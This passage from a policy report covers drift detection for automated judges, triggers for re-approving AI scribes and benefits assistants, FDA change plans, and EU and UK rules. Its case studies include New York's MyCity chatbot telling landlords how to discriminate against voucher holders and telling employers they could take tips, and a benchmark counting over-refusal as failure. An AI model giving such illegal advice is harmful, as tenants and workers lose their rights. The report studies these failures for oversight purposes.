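| Only the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt for the judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt and a worse system | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

When the judge was switched to a new model, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the main alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones, so the switch was unlikely to make the method wrongly blame the system. The method missed the same change in ten of the 60 runs on summaries. In another comparison in the paper, the detection rate for chatbot answers is only 97%, which suggests that two of the 60 alarms came before the judge had changed.

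The stricter prompt is a better test because it does push the system's scores down. On chatbot answers, the method blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs. With W at 50, the figure was 91. On summaries, it was right in all 120 runs with W at 300. (Li writes "240/240", but the two sets of runs add up to 120.)

In half of those runs, however, the system had also got worse, and Li still counts a verdict against the judge as correct because nobody can trust the system's scores until the judge has been fixed. That is sensible, but a hospital that takes "the judge changed" to mean "the scribe is fine" could keep using a faulty scribe. The hospital should have doctors review some recent notes before it dismisses the alarm.

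Li also compared the anchor process with a rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary test on the latest results every time a new one arrives. When nothing had changed, the z-test gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% on summaries, compared with 3% on both for the anchor process. Li calls the repeated z-test the industry default but cites no survey of what companies do. A more careful method, with a threshold set on separate data, kept false alarms to 8% on chatbot answers but detected the new judge model in only 8% of runs.

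The anchor set has to be large enough, and the judge has to re-score it often enough. When Li used 50 anchor cases, re-scored one after every 20 outputs, and made the judge much harsher, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. A hospital with too few anchors could replace a good scribe because the judge had changed. Even with 200 anchors, the process typically needed about 500 outputs to detect the new model. A scribe that writes 10,000 notes a month produces that many in about a day and a half.

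*Who Drifted* is a preprint by a single author, and none of its data are clinical. The method assumes that the human scores stay valid. If a guideline changes and a new judge model follows it, the judge's scores will differ from the old labels and the method will report a fault in the judge. A hospital would need to update the affected labels and set a new baseline. Fixed anchors can't show whether the judge is reliable on new kinds of patients, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review fresh cases too. If the judge rarely detects omissions, steady anchor scores may only mean that it is still missing them.

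### When the average hides a fault

An overall rate can look stable while one group of patients gets much worse notes. Suppose an update makes the scribe worse at telephone visits (the figures are invented):

| Type of visit | Share of notes | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Telephone | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| In person | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 2.5% |

The error rate for telephone visits has risen sixfold, but the overall rate has gone up by only half a percentage point. The hospital's CUSUM, with its alarm threshold at 4, would take about 2,500 reviews, or nearly a year, to raise an alarm. If in-person notes had improved slightly at the same time, the overall rate might not have changed.

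A separate chart for telephone visits would need only about 60 reviews. But a random sample of 50 notes a week contains two or three from telephone visits, so reaching 60 would take about 24 weeks. If reviewers deliberately read ten telephone notes a week, it would take six weeks.

Li's experiments show the same effect. When quality fell in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder version of the fault, whether the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs. A monitor with a separate process for each topic and criterion almost never detected it at 10%, but did so in half the runs at 20% and in 72% at 30%.

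Separate charts bring back the problem of repeated testing, because each one can give a false alarm. Li had 30 combinations of topic and criterion for the chatbot answers. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 10%, each betting process had to reach a stake of 300, instead of the 10 that a single process would need. Because the stake grows by multiplication, reaching 300 takes only about two and a half times as long as reaching 10. A hospital can therefore monitor quite a few groups, but it should choose them before looking at the results, because if it searches through hundreds of possible groups afterwards, it will find one that looks bad by chance.

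Li's anchor set pools all the topics, so it has the weakness the separate processes are meant to avoid. If a new judge model scored notes differently only when the patient spoke Hausa, and most of the anchor notes came from visits in English, the anchor process could easily miss the change.

The rule of 3 also applies to each group separately. If 3,000 clean reviews include 150 notes from telephone visits, the overall error rate is below one in 1,000, but the rate for telephone visits could be as high as one in 50. Some groups will always be too small for any of these methods. A clinic that sees 20 Hausa speakers a year could find no errors in their notes even if the true error rate were 14%. But a Hausa-speaking doctor could check all 20 notes in an afternoon and correct any mistakes.

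## What should force a new approval

In re-certification, a named authority reviews fresh evidence and renews, narrows or refuses a system's approval for its role. A doctor who corrects 20 of an AI scribe's notes by hand protects those 20 patients, but re-certification is still needed to decide whether the scribe should keep writing notes for Hausa speakers.

Monitoring tracks a system in daily use and retesting checks it on a set of cases, but both can go on for years without anyone deciding anything. For example, a hospital may rerun its tests after every update without ever having said what result would end its use of an AI scribe. A rollback restores an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. It is quick because the earlier version already has an approval, though that approval may be out of date if a guideline has changed since. Withdrawal removes the system from its role.

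Few people want to reopen their own decisions, and whoever bought the scribe has little reason to ask whether it is still a good purchase. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance what will require a new approval.

### Four triggers and how people get round them

The simplest trigger is a date. An approval that lapses after twelve months forces a review even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it can catch slow changes, such as a new mix of patients. But it is slow to catch sudden changes. Suppose a hospital's AI scribe writes 10,000 notes a month, and an update raises the share with serious errors from 2% to 4%. If no other check detects the problem, it will last six months on average before the annual review and add about 1,200 faulty notes. A vendor can also hold back a risky update until the week after the review.

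Requiring approval for each significant change means the review happens before the change can cause harm. But the hospital has to know about the change, and even its vendor may not know when a developer points a general model name to a new version. New patients and revised guidelines wouldn't trigger a review, because they don't change the product. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds a similar gap in the FDA's quality rules for devices. Under those rules, design changes trigger testing after release, but generative AI may drift without any discrete change.

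Vendors can also avoid a change trigger by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose a hospital requires approval when an update alters the outcome of more than 2% of its saved cases. Ten updates that each alter a different 1.5% will change 15% of the cases without any approval. The hospital can prevent this by comparing each update with the version it last approved, not the one just before it. The second update would then bring the total to 3% and require approval.

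A measured signal, such as an alarm on the chart of errors from the random audit, can force a new approval even when nobody knows the cause. But it misses failures that aren't counted. If an automated judge rarely notices omissions, the chart will stay flat while they increase. People can also manipulate this trigger without breaking any rule, because the error rate depends heavily on the instructions for counting. Whoever would have to explain an alarm shouldn't set those instructions.

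Serious incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, but usually only after someone has been harmed. Many harms are also never recorded as incidents. For example, a claimant who wrongly believes she isn't entitled to a benefit won't complain about not getting it. An organisation can also avoid a new approval by blaming the user, which is easy with an AI scribe because a doctor signed the note.

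An incident trigger can also be too sensitive. At 10,000 notes a month, a limit of one missing allergy per 1,000 notes permits ten a month. If each one forced a new approval, the scribe would always be under review, even while performing within the limit the hospital had accepted. The trigger has to be something the hospital did not agree to accept, such as severe harm or a new kind of dangerous error.

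### A plan for the scribe

A hospital needs all four triggers because each one misses something that another can catch. This plan is an invented example, and another hospital might reasonably choose different numbers.

| Trigger | Threshold | Evidence required | Fallback during the review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Twelve months since the last approval | A new random audit; labels that match current guidelines; cases from patient groups that have grown | The scribe continues for up to 30 days, then stops | Clinical safety committee, including patients |
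| Change | A new model, a new use, or an important fact gained or lost in more than 2% of 500 saved notes, compared with the approved version | Two weeks of shadow deployment; a blind comparison by doctors, with a separate count of omissions | The approved version stays in use; if its developer has retired it, doctors write their own notes | Clinical safety officer; the committee for a new use |
| Signal | The error chart reaches its alarm line | A doctors' review of recent notes; new scores for the anchor set | The previous version, if the fault began with an update; otherwise no scribe for the affected visits | Clinical safety officer |
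| Incident | Severe harm to which a note contributed, or a new kind of dangerous error | The log and the recording; a search for similar errors in earlier notes | No scribe for that kind of visit from the same day | Medical director, with advice from outside the hospital |

Under the 30-day limit in the first row, the approval ends even if the committee never meets. Without the limit, an overdue review would have the same effect as a renewal. The last column should not include anyone who bought the scribe or whose budget depends on it. Changes below the 2% threshold still need a retest, but not a new decision.

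The hospital must be able to carry out its fallback. If managers have shortened appointments because the scribe saves time, doctors may not be able to go back to writing their own notes. Those notes will have omissions too, so switching off the scribe isn't automatically the safest choice. The hospital should also save the faulty version's outputs before it rolls back, or it may never find out what went wrong.

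### Approving changes in advance

Some changes are predictable enough to approve in advance. American device law allows this through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing and testing each one, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to start planning while they design the product, because the plan is part of the initial application.

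In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to at least two devices that draft reports on chest X-rays, which helps with development and review but isn't permission to sell, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A plan for such a device might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a sealed test set. Extending the device to CT scans would need a new submission.

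Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first of these plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the FDA wrote its guidance. They suit software whose developer knows what the next version will involve. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that changes to generative systems are hard to specify in advance. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model doesn't know what next year's model will be, so it can't describe it.

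A medical device manufacturer could write a change plan that specifies the test instead of the change, so that any new model that passes may go into the device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorised, has suggested something similar. In its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the writer recalls describing a change plan as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". But the regulator would also be approving in advance every fault that the test can't detect. If the test relies on an automated judge that is poor at detecting omissions, a model that leaves out more information could enter the device without breaking the plan.

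### The FDA's discussion paper

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, the FDA tries to think through these problems and asks 26 questions. The document is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses.

The paper sorts software functions by how independently they act and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. A function may give information, direct the user towards an action, act under a professional's supervision, or act alone. Innolitics lists several of the paper's examples. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although both only give information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks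 below starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer doesn't make it less directive, and a conversation that begins with general information can turn into instructions. A product can therefore become riskier while its official description stays the same. If a symptom checker used to list possible causes but tells people to go to hospital after an update, it has moved along the first axis. A team that compares saved answers from before and after an update should record how directive each answer is, as well as whether it is correct.

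The paper models testing before release on the way medicine assesses doctors. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning on a sample of the cases she might meet, then have her practise under supervision. The equivalent for a device is benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. The benchmarks cover up to ten elements, such as recognising emergencies, staying within scope, calculating doses and serving different groups of patients equally well. Refusing too many reasonable requests also counts as a failure. Clinical confirmation can range from running the device on past patients' data to shadow deployment or a randomised trial. The manufacturer tests the finished device, not the model alone.

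The comparison with doctors works less well after an update, because the update puts a different model under the same name, while a doctor who passed an exam last month is still the same person. A doctor's skills also tend to go together, so a sample of them is good evidence about the rest. Models are less predictable, and Chen and colleagues' drug-name test showed that a model that has learned a fact won't necessarily apply it. Tests for a model therefore probably have to cover more ground than a doctor's exam and be repeated more often.

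Re-approval also needs a pass mark. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* quotes two options from the paper: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The median standard will usually be easier to meet, because about half of clinicians do better than the median.

After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks and compare the results with those from before release. This gives every version the same baseline, but according to the paper, the questions in public benchmarks may leak into training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients. A new model could score higher than the old one for any of these reasons. Some of the repeated tests should therefore use cases that the model's developer can't have seen.

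The FDA hasn't decided which changes would need its permission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from an entry in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation by the FDA before the change takes effect. The paper also raises the question of how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Manufacturers can require notice of updates in their contracts and run technical checks for updates that come without notice. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a test every night. This could reveal an abrupt change in the model by the next morning, but it wouldn't reveal a change in the patients.

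### Less evidence before release, more after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs and checks for drift. Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. A study before release measures one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. (Innolitics sells help with both kinds of testing.)

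The argument is right about what monitoring can find, but it leaves out that patients bear the risk in the meantime, while the manufacturer saves money by testing less. Suppose a manufacturer tests a device on 100 cases and finds no dangerous failure. By the rule of 3, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If 5,000 patients a month then use the device and monitoring takes two months to reveal the problem, up to 300 patients could experience a dangerous failure. With 300 clean cases before release, the upper limit would be 1%, or 100 patients. Skipping those 200 additional cases could therefore mean up to 200 more failures, though the true rate may be far lower.

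A smaller release would improve the exchange. If only 200 patients used the device in each of the first two months, the same 3% would mean at most about 12 failures. The exchange also depends on the monitoring being done. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept one.

### Responses to the paper

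*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Developers are best equipped to evaluate the model and the product's instructions, but only the clinic can see that its interpreted visits have tripled. Even if developers are fully responsible, hospitals will need a duty to report such changes to them.

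Businesses worry more about where the FDA sets boundaries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but opposes abrupt boundaries between categories. If a small difference in classification leads to much heavier requirements, the Chamber expects manufacturers to design around the boundary instead of the risk. This concern is fair, and the evidence required can rise gradually with risk. But someone still has to set a threshold for new approval, because an approval is either required or not.

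The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". Such tests would make updates easier to judge, because they would show a decline in recognising emergencies that a general score could hide.

People also disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that in January 2025 AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to approval. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before release fit existing processes but those for monitoring may need new authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly require changes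 to the law.

Congress may make some rules on when software changes need a new approval. *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, from ExecutiveGov, describes a draft by Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, that would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the agency is aiming for formal guidance, but the law firm Covington thinks this could take months or years.

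The FDA's decision may not apply to an ordinary AI scribe. Hall Render includes clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the agency's authority, though Crowell & Moring advises companies to reassess if a documentation tool also generates clinical content. If a scribe isn't a medical device, the hospital's own triggers for a new approval may be the only ones.

### Rules in Europe and Britain

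The European Union's AI Act already requires providers to carry out a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A hospital that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, so rewriting a product's instructions could have legal consequences.

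Providers must also collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The Act therefore partly covers changes, signals and incidents, but it leaves providers to choose most of the thresholds.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including some in education and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. This spares providers from reassessing every old product at once, but it also rewards them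 for postponing improvements or describing them as minor.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, joined the FDA and Health Canada in 2023 in publishing principles for predetermined change plans. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope, proportionate to risk, based on evidence, transparent and designed for the product's whole life. The principles are guidance for manufacturers and don't cover when a hospital should reconsider a product. Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.

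### When a review costs more than it saves

Every review delays good updates as well as bad ones. For example, an AI scribe might write 10,000 notes a month and make serious errors in 2% of them. A good update would halve that rate, and a bad one would double it. Without a review, the hospital would take about eight weeks to notice a bad update.

| Length of review | Errors from delaying a good update | Errors from releasing a bad update without review | Share of bad updates above which review prevents more errors than it causes |
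|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten weeks | 230 | 370 | 38% |
| Two weeks | 46 | 370 | 11% |

If fewer than 38% of updates are bad, a ten-week review does more harm than good, even if it catches every bad one. A two-week review is worthwhile once more than 11% are bad. These figures favour quick reviews, but they hold only if bad updates do moderate harm. An update that made the model leave out most allergies would change the result, and a short review might miss a rarer fault.

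Urgent repairs need a faster route. A hospital could immediately allow a narrow fix for a confirmed danger, but require a review within two weeks and have the fix expire if the review isn't completed. Without these limits, vendors would have a reason to call every update urgent.

Reviews also cost small vendors more in proportion to their sales. Reading 3,000 notes takes 250 hours, or $30,000 at $120 an hour. That is $300 per hospital for a vendor with 100 hospitals, but $10,000 per hospital for a vendor with three. Frequent approvals could therefore strengthen the few companies that already dominate the market. The FDA paper asks whether independent organisations could run benchmarks and maintain test data, which would let small vendors share the cost. Each hospital would still need some cases of its own, because a shared test can't represent that hospital's patients and becomes easier to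 train for as more companies use it.

The triggers for a new approval should still be strict. After two years of "minor" updates, an AI scribe may have a new model, new instructions and a different group of patients, while the hospital relies on an approval for the original. Instead of loosening the triggers, the hospital can shorten the review by preparing the cases, reviewers and pass marks before an update arrives.

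### Does version pinning help?

With version pinning, the vendor's software requests one dated version of a model until somebody decides to switch. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate pinning and notice of any changes with the model's developer. Pinning makes it much easier to enforce a rule that a changed model needs new approval, because the model should no longer change while its name stays the same. It also lets the hospital keep using the pinned version while it reviews the next one.

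But pinning covers only the model, so the vendor can still rewrite the instructions. Customers also can't independently confirm that they are getting the version they asked for. Pinning ends when the developer retires the model, so in practice the developer sets the date of the hospital's next approval.

A pinned model also keeps its faults and its outdated knowledge. Outdated knowledge matters little for a scribe, which mostly needs to record what people said. But an assistant that answers medical questions from what it learned in training can become less safe every month without changing, because it may go on recommending a drug that regulators have withdrawn.

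### Giving a system independence in stages

Staged autonomy limits the harm from a wrong approval by giving a system more independence only as evidence accumulates. An assistant that sorts patients' messages might at first suggest to a nurse which ones need a reply that day. Later it could set the priority itself, with a nurse checking before the end of the shift. Eventually it might work alone on a few kinds of message, such as requests to move an appointment.

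The clinic should decide how many supervised cases it needs based on the failure rate it can accept. After 300 messages without a dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 dangerous mistakes a month if the assistant sorts 10,000 messages a month without supervision. 300 cases could be enough for requests to move appointments, where there may be little chance of a dangerous mistake, but that is far too few for messages about symptoms.

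Supervised cases can also make a system look better than it is. A nurse who sees the assistant's suggestion first may agree with it for that reason, so nurses should sort some messages without seeing the suggestion. When nurses correct a mistake, the clinic has to count it against the assistant even though no patient was harmed, because nobody will be there to correct such mistakes at the next stage.

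Some designs keep the most dangerous decisions away from the model. According to Innolitics, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to handle the conversation around a fixed protocol, with clinicians supervising. After an update, the model in such a product could still misinterpret what a patient says, but it couldn't change the protocol.

A new version of the model shouldn't automatically be given the old version's independence. When the model changes, the message assistant should go back at least one stage, and it can move forward again quickly if its decisions match or improve on the old version's. Going back a stage requires nurses who still have the time and skill to check the assistant's work, so the clinic can't do it if it has already cut their jobs to pay for the assistant.

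## Public administration: when the law sets the correct answer

An official who checks a benefits assistant can usually look up the correct answer in the law, whereas clinicians check an assistant's work against their professional judgement. This should make assistants easier to test in public administration, but legal rules have start dates and often end dates, so a correct answer can become wrong from one day to the next.

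The people who ask the questions are also in a weaker position. Patients can often see another doctor, and airline passengers can choose another airline next time, but usually only one authority can grant a particular benefit. Kevin Kim, a New York City commissioner whose department helped create a chatbot for businesses, once mentioned a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about refunds and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024).

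Public authorities also generally have to explain their decisions and let people appeal, so testers should grade the reason as well as the result. If a system rightly refuses a claim but gives the claimant's income as the reason, when the real problem is that she hasn't lived in the country long enough, she may spend weeks gathering payslips for an appeal she can't win.

### Answers, recommendations and decisions

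Suppose a woman is entitled to a benefit and a language model wrongly concludes that she earns too much. The consequences depend on what the model is for:

- **Answering her question.** She believes the answer and doesn't apply. There is no decision to appeal against, and the department has no record of her.
- **Recommending a decision to an official.** The caseworker may catch the mistake before refusing her claim. But in the mammography experiment, even very experienced readers often followed wrong suggestions.
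- **Deciding the claim.** She receives a refusal with reasons and a deadline for appealing.

She has the least protection when the mistake is in an informal answer, although that use looks the least risky.

A recommendation can also turn into a decision without any change to the software. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture believes cuts have made it infeasible to keep a person involved. If caseworkers have no time to read a system's recommendations, the system is in effect deciding the claims. An agency that loses its reviewers should treat the unreviewed system as a new use and reconsider its approval.

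### An income limit that changes on 1 April

Suppose the income limit for an invented benefit rises from £1,000 to £1,100 a month on 1 April. In January, the department stored 400 test questions with reference answers. Ten of them ask what the limit is, and six ask whether someone earning between £1,000 and £1,100 qualifies. Those 16 reference answers become wrong on 1 April. As with a revised medical guideline, an assistant that follows the new rule then scores worse than one that still quotes the old limit.

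The department can't simply replace the 16 answers, because the old limit still applies to March. For someone who earns £1,060 a month, the correct answer depends on which month she is asking about:

| She asks on | About | Limit that applies | Correct answer |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 20 March | March | £1,000 | Not entitled |
| 20 March | April | £1,100 | Entitled from 1 April |
| 10 April | March | £1,000 | Not entitled for that month |
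| 10 April | April | £1,100 | Entitled |

Each test case needs the date of the question, the period the question covers, the legal provision that settles it, and the dates when that provision starts and stops applying. When a provision changes, software can list every case tied to it. A lawyer then updates the answers, and the team re-runs those cases.

Governments usually announce such changes beforehand, so the department can run the test in March, on a copy of the system with the new guidance loaded and the date set to 1 April. If the copy still gives £1,000 as the April limit, the retrieval step may be finding an old page, or the model may be using a figure from its training. If the department can't fix the fault in time, it can start sending questions about the limit to a person on 1 April.

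A random audit would find the problem much more slowly. GOV.UK Chat handled about 2,100 questions a week in its first seven weeks. If 2% of them concerned this limit, about 43 people a week could get a wrong answer, but a weekly audit of 50 random answers would include only one about the limit on average.

Dated cases won't catch every change in the law, because a court can change what a provision means even when its wording stays the same, sometimes for past periods too. Lawyers therefore have to watch for judgments as well as new regulations. The department should also keep the expired answers. If an appeal about a March refusal is heard in September, someone will need to know what the correct answer was in March.

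### Wrongly refusing and wrongly granting

Suppose 1,000 people ask a benefits assistant whether they qualify, and 300 of them do. The assistant gives the wrong answer to 5% of each group. Everyone who gets a "yes" applies, everyone who gets a "no" gives up, and caseworkers reject 90% of the applications from people who don't qualify.

| | Wrong answers | Still wrong after the official decision |
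|---|---:|---:|
| Entitled, but the assistant said no | 15 | 15 |
| Not entitled, but the assistant said yes | 35 | 3.5 |

After the official decisions, more than four times as many people are wrongly without the benefit as are wrongly receiving it, even though the accuracy score suggests that wrong "yes" answers are the bigger problem. Auditors are also more likely to find the wrong payments, because they can sample the department's payments but not the people who never applied.

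A wrong "yes" can still do harm. The other 31 or 32 people have wasted their time and the caseworkers', and one of them may have cut her working hours because she expected the money. Anyone the department pays by mistake may later have to repay the money. If the system decides claims itself, no caseworker catches the wrong "yes" answers, so the department would have to weigh the two errors again.

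An acceptable rate of wrongful refusal depends on whether people can find out about the mistake and get their money. Entitlement is a right, but that doesn't mean the only acceptable rate is zero, because human caseworkers also refuse people wrongly and the law deals with this mainly by letting claimants appeal. Nobody can appeal against a chatbot's answer, so there is a good argument for a stricter limit on wrong "no" answers from an assistant than on wrong refusals by a system whose decisions people can challenge.

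Lawyers should write the reference answers, because they know what the provisions mean and how tribunals read them. Caseworkers know which facts people forget to mention. Welfare advisers meet people the department has turned away, and claimants know what it is like to go a month without the money. Each group has a partial view. Advisers see few wrongful grants, for example, and caseworkers rarely meet people who never applied. All four groups should advise on the limits, but an official who answers to the public should set and publish them. The finance department shouldn't decide alone, because every wrongful refusal saves it money.

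### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service first tested GOV.UK Chat inside government, where colleagues tried to break it and experts graded its answers. It then invited 1,000 users, as it reports in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Nearly 70% of users in that 2023 test found the answers useful, but people who don't know the rules can find a wrong answer useful. The agency acknowledges in *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that the answers were not as accurate as a site like GOV.UK requires.

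Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that were within scope. The Government Digital Service counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, so many of the 10% of answers that fail are incomplete rather than false.

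The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, it answers about 79% of in-scope questions accurately. Accuracy on a single topic could also be lower than the overall figure. If 67 of the 1,338 questions concerned one benefit and 60 of those answers were accurate, the 95% interval for accuracy on that benefit would run from 80% to 95%.

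An incomplete answer can mislead someone as badly as a false one. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes how a chatbot, apparently GOV.UK Chat, omitted a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied. This account is second-hand but fits the Government Digital Service's own description of the errors.

After the release in the app, the Government Digital Service reported the same level of performance as in the latest pilot. At that level, up to about 1,300 of the first 15,000 questions would have received an inaccurate answer. The Service writes that the assistant "does not attempt to provide advice", but someone who asks whether she can get help while unable to work is deciding whether to apply, and will probably treat the answer as advice.

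The Government Digital Service tests changes to its assistant using questions with known answers, an automated judge, and expert reviewers from its own staff and other departments. It also monitors live use and flags possible problems for people to review. Its description of these methods doesn't mention tying test cases to the dates on which rules change. The team avoids fixes aimed at single questions, because improvements have to work across the hundreds of thousands of pages the assistant covers. Dated test cases would fit this policy, since they check an answer without determining it. The team could start with the benefits and taxes that people ask about most.

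The Government Digital Service planned to start testing later in 2026 how to offer the assistant on the GOV.UK website. It is also experimenting with AI that completes tasks for users. If such a tool filled in an application using the wrong rule, the claimant could end up making a false statement to the department. The existing accuracy tests cover only answers, so they couldn't justify using AI to complete tasks.

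### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help business owners with the city's rules. The news organisations The Markup and The City tested it in 2024. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* reports that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take their workers' tips.

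In both cases the chatbot wrongly said the practice was allowed, and the people at risk were tenants and workers who might never have used it. A survey of its users could easily have missed the problem, because an employer may be satisfied with an answer that lets him keep the tips. But a lawyer could have written a test case for either question before the launch.

The city kept the chatbot online. Days after the investigation appeared, The City's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) found it still encouraging illegal behaviour. The page now carried a more prominent warning that the chatbot was "a beta product" and that people should not use its responses as legal advice. Business owners therefore couldn't rely on the chatbot for its intended purpose of explaining the rules.

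Almost two years later, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), and cited its cost of about $500,000 as an example of waste. On 30 January 2026, The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the administration didn't yet have a date for taking it down. VICE describes the chatbot as already gone, but may have been referring to the announcement.

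The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concludes that the city managed both the wider MyCity project and its contracts poorly. The city had spent $100 million on MyCity, about 200 times the chatbot's reported cost. The chatbot's errors had been public since 2024, but the city kept it running until a new mayor, facing a budget gap, ended it. A rule suspending the service after one confirmed piece of illegal advice could have stopped it much earlier.

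### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public health system. It classes its ambient scribe as "high-impact", which triggers safeguards such as testing before release. But it didn't class two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, as high-impact, even though it lets staff use both with patients' information.

In its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. It classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes, which the scribe also writes. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The office rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that may go into a patient's record.

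The VA's system for reporting safety problems receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the form had no category for AI and the department couldn't tell which notes AI had helped to write. The inspectors also didn't measure how often the chat tools make mistakes, but cited error rates from Asgari and colleagues' study, which tested different set-ups.

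VA agreed to the inspectors' second and third recommendations, and to the first in principle. By April 2027 it plans to produce guidance on clinical use of these tools, with testing and monitoring, and to track AI-related risks in its safety reports. The inspectors had used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They said this wasn't a high-impact use because the tool wasn't the principal basis for their decisions.

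### What American agencies must do

That phrase comes from a memorandum known as M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, their safety or their access to critical government services. For these uses, agencies must:

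- test the system before deployment, if necessary by sending it queries and observing the outputs;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone uninvolved in the development reviews and a named person signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in the software, its data or its context;
- train the people who operate it and provide human oversight;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
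- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

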